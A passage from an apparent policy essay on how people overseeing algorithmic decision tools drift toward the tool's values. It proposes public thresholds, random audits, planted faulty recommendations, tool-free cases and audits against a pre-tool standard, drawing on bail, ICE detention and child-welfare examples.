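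Withholding a tool's recommendation doesn't make overseers independent if someone else is telling them what to do. ICE's New York office detained nearly all low-risk people even when the tool left the decision to supervisors.

### Choosing the threshold in public

A legislature or court could set the threshold openly, as Engel and colleagues propose for needless detentions. This would move the value judgement from a vendor to someone whom voters or higher courts can hold to account, though it would not make overseers think more independently. An overseer who defers to the tool or absorbs its threshold would then at least be following a standard set by someone with the authority to choose it.

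*Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the EU's AI Act gives no specific guidance on what kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable, and that the technical standards are unlikely to settle every such question. The developers and users of each system will have to decide many of these questions.

Kentucky shows that a threshold set by a legislature can change decisions quickly, though judges can still resist it. ICE chose its detention tool's settings itself and repeatedly changed them to suit its officers and its own policy, which shows why public approval matters. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have had to defend the tool in public before using it.

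A public threshold can still be bad, and overseers who have learned to follow it will repeat its fault in their own judgements. A threshold can also go out of date. A limit on needless detentions that made sense when courts had no other way to get people to their hearings may be too high once courts send reminders by text message.

### Making it safe to override

The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a tool's output because they fear the consequences if the tool later turns out to have been right. If so, an institution can reduce those consequences.

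An agency could review a random sample of decisions instead of singling out overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess mention audits triggered by departures from the advice as one source of the penalty. Suppose officers override 100 of 1,000 recommendations, and the agency reviews each override. For the same amount of work, it could review 100 decisions chosen at random from all 1,000. Each decision would then have a one-in-ten chance of review whether or not the officer followed the tool, and the agency would learn something about the 900 decisions it had not been reviewing.

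Reviewers should also see the file as it was when the decision was made, without the outcome, since a sound decision can still end badly. If overriding requires a written reason, as it did at ICE, agreeing should require one too. Neither Mummolo's study of police paperwork nor the study of bail judges before elections tested whether protecting people from blame makes them override more wisely.

There is a real danger that protecting overseers' overrides would not improve decisions. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges did worse than the tool, so protecting their overrides would protect their mistakes. In Virginia, it would have protected racial disparities as well as leniency towards young people. Overseers would therefore need regular feedback on how their forecasts turned out and whom their overrides helped, and this feedback would need to be kept separate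 from decisions about pay and promotion.

Protecting overseers from blame for departing from a tool's priorities helps only if they are deferring to the tool. Overseers who agree with those priorities won't want to depart from them.

### Planting faults on purpose

An institution can test whether overseers notice faulty values by using closed cases. It could mix recommendations from an altered copy of the tool with sound ones and count how many of each the overseers object to. This would give the hit rate and false alarm rate that signal detection theory requires. Knowing that faults are likely might also keep overseers alert, as the warning did in the tissue experiments.

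The altered copy needs faulty values but accurate facts. For example, it could calculate every risk correctly but recommend detention above 0.15, when the law implies a threshold of 0.40. A reviewer can learn very little from a single recommendation, because a sound tool might also recommend detaining someone with a risk of 0.41. Reviewers would have to see a batch of cases together, with the risks displayed, and judge whether the recommendations as a whole followed the right standard.

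Small tests will detect only large changes. If a reviewer spots 80 percent of 20 planted faults one year and 50 percent of 20 similar ones the next, the fall is just about large enough to distinguish from chance, but a fall from 60 to 50 percent is not. Agencies would do better to pool the results of many reviewers than to grade each one.

Allegheny County accidentally ran a similar test when its software displayed wrong scores, but those errors were factual. The European hiring and lending experiment is closer to a test for faulty values, though participants had a financial incentive to fail it.

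A reviewer who fails the test by letting the altered recommendations through may have thought them wrong and kept quiet, or may have seen nothing wrong with them. Asking the reviewer in confidence afterwards which recommendations they personally disagreed with would help to distinguish deference from absorption. The answers wouldn't show whether the reviewer had ever held the stricter standard, so the first test should take place before they start using the tool.

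Tests may use live cases only if someone cancels the planted recommendation before it takes effect. Otherwise, an officer who misses a planted recommendation to detain could send a real person to jail.

### Working without the tool

People who always work with a tool may lose the ability to work without it, or never acquire it. During the drafting of the AI Act, the European Parliament warned that people "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills", in an opinion quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Allegheny County's workers had learned to screen calls before their tool arrived, but their successors will not have had that training.

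One remedy is to have staff decide some cases without the tool. Dane County's trial did this for about half of its cases, and an agency could do it for far fewer. In the earlier example, the tool is right 90 percent of the time and the doctors are right 80 percent of the time. If the doctors normally follow the tool but handle one patient in twenty alone, overall accuracy falls from 90 to 89.5 percent. That is one extra mistake in every 200 cases, which may be too many in a cancer clinic but acceptable in an office that sorts routine applications. Where it is too many, staff can practise without the tool on old files instead.

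Tool-free cases can also show whether the tool's influence persists. Suppose officers used to release most people whose risk they estimated at 30 percent. If they now detain such people even without the tool, and their risk estimates haven't changed, their threshold for detention has probably dropped. A gradual shift in policy across the agency would produce the same pattern, so the agency would need to compare officers who use the tool heavily with those who rarely see it.

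### Auditing against an older standard

All of these checks depend on a standard that has not drifted along with the overseers. Before introducing a tool, an institution can set this standard by writing down how it thinks people should weigh the two kinds of mistake. It can add sample cases with the decisions that experienced staff considered right at the time. Later, people who have never used the tool can decide a sample of recent cases by that standard, and the institution can compare their decisions with its overseers'.

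Outside auditing is the remedy aimed most directly at absorption. If officers' threshold for detention has slipped from a risk of 0.40 to 0.30, as in the earlier example, outside auditors will still mark every detention of someone whose risk falls between the two as a departure from the original standard. They can see that the threshold has moved, but they can't determine why from the decisions alone.

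In the field evidence, immigration judges came closest to such an audit when they reviewed ICE's detentions without seeing its tool's results. It was a poor audit because the judges may have had different evidence from ICE. OpenAI researchers came closer to the right design when they kept giving their raters comparisons with summaries from one unchanging model. Neither case tests whether an audit returns overseers to their earlier standard after they have moved away from it.

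Passi and Singh also recommend independent review of AI agents' failures, with access to the relevant records. To catch value drift, reviewers would also need to see ordinary cases, because a tool that is slightly too harsh in every case may never cause an incident worth reporting.

Competent auditors who haven't been exposed to AI tools will get harder to find as the tools spread. A retired judge may remember how courts worked before risk scores, but a new law graduate may have studied with AI since school. A second reviewer who uses the same tool every day is a poor substitute, so two-person checks such as the one in Article 14 of the EU AI Act protect much better against one person's lapse of attention than against a drift in judgement that both people share.

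An old standard can also be wrong. If officers have learned something that its writers didn't know, such as how often people lose their jobs after a few days in jail, the institution should be able to change it. But overseers who want it changed should have to give a reason that people outside the arrangement can check. It isn't enough to say that a 30 percent risk now seems high to them, because that is the drift the audit was meant to find.
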